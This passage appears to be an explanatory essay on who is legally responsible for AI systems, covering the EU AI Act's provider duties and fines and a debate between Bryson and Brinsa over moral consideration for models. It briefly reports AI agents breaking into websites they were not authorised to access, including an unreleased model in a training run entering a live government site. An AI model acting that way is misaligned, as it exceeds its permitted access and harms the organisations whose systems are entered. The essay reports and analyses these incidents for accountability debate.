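The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets out in advance who is responsible for AI systems. It places duties on people and organisations, and none on the systems themselves. Most of the duties fall on the provider, meaning the person, company or public body that develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. Organisations that use AI systems in their work also have duties, mainly for uses the Act classes as high-risk.

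Providers of general-purpose models, including large language models, must document how they built the models and give information to businesses that build on them. Providers of the most capable models must also test for and reduce serious risks, protect the models against attack, and report serious incidents without undue delay. OpenAI emailed a tip-off address four weeks after it had documented the breach, which would be hard to defend under a reporting rule like this.

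Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore face a fine of up to €300 million. The Commission must find that the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently. This requirement concerns the company's quality of will, or at least its care, and not the model's.

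The fines do not compensate anyone, so a customer in Moffatt's position would still need to rely on other law, such as contract, negligence or product liability law. The Act also generally excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, though not testing in real-world conditions. Lawyers could therefore argue either way about a training run in which an unreleased model broke into a live government website. Australia's planned standards would avoid that argument because they would require security controls at every stage of development.

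### Bryson's objection to moral consideration for models

Joanna Bryson, a researcher in AI ethics and governance, thinks concern for models makes people less willing to enforce even clear legal duties. In *Anthropic's AI Psychosis Is Covering Up a Gambling Problem*, Bryson (2026) accuses Anthropic of promoting moral consideration for its models to have something "that will both be theirs but not their responsibility". On this view, the company wants profits and glory without liability. Bryson argues that only humans can be responsible in human society, because responsibility depends on expectations that members of a society enforce on one another, and software that anyone can perfectly clone and freely delete cannot take part in that enforcement. If Anthropic's agents did serious damage, Bryson would hold accountable everyone whose job was to keep the company in line, including regulators.

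The accusation about motive is speculative. Brinsa points out that Anthropic's constitution for Claude calls the company "ultimately responsible" for the model. A company planning to disown its model would have little reason to publish that.

Brinsa, writing four days before Bryson, also offers a reply to the underlying worry. Duties to an AI, if there are any, would add to a company's duties to its customers without cancelling them. A dog's owner must not mistreat it and must also pay if it bites the postman, and the first duty does not weaken the second. Like the baby in Behdadi's argument, a model could be owed something even if it cannot be held responsible for anything.

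Bryson could accept all of this and say that people are not so logical. If the public comes to see Claude as a someone, they may direct their anger at Claude. Brinsa, who shares some of this concern, fears that debates about consciousness take up attention that should be on the company, and that users who think a chatbot is sentient may feel rude checking its answers. The reply about duties doesn't address these concerns, because it is about what companies owe, not what people will notice.

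None of the five incidents tests Bryson's prediction, because none depended on a company's claim that its model deserved moral consideration. Anthropic's own conduct would be better evidence. Information Age reports that its agents have also hacked other organisations' websites, though the company told the inquiry in Australia that it had found no breaches of government sites there. Its head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said that it would have reported any such breach "within a matter of days or sooner". He was making a commitment on the company's behalf, and the people whose systems its agents have entered can say whether it notified them as quickly.
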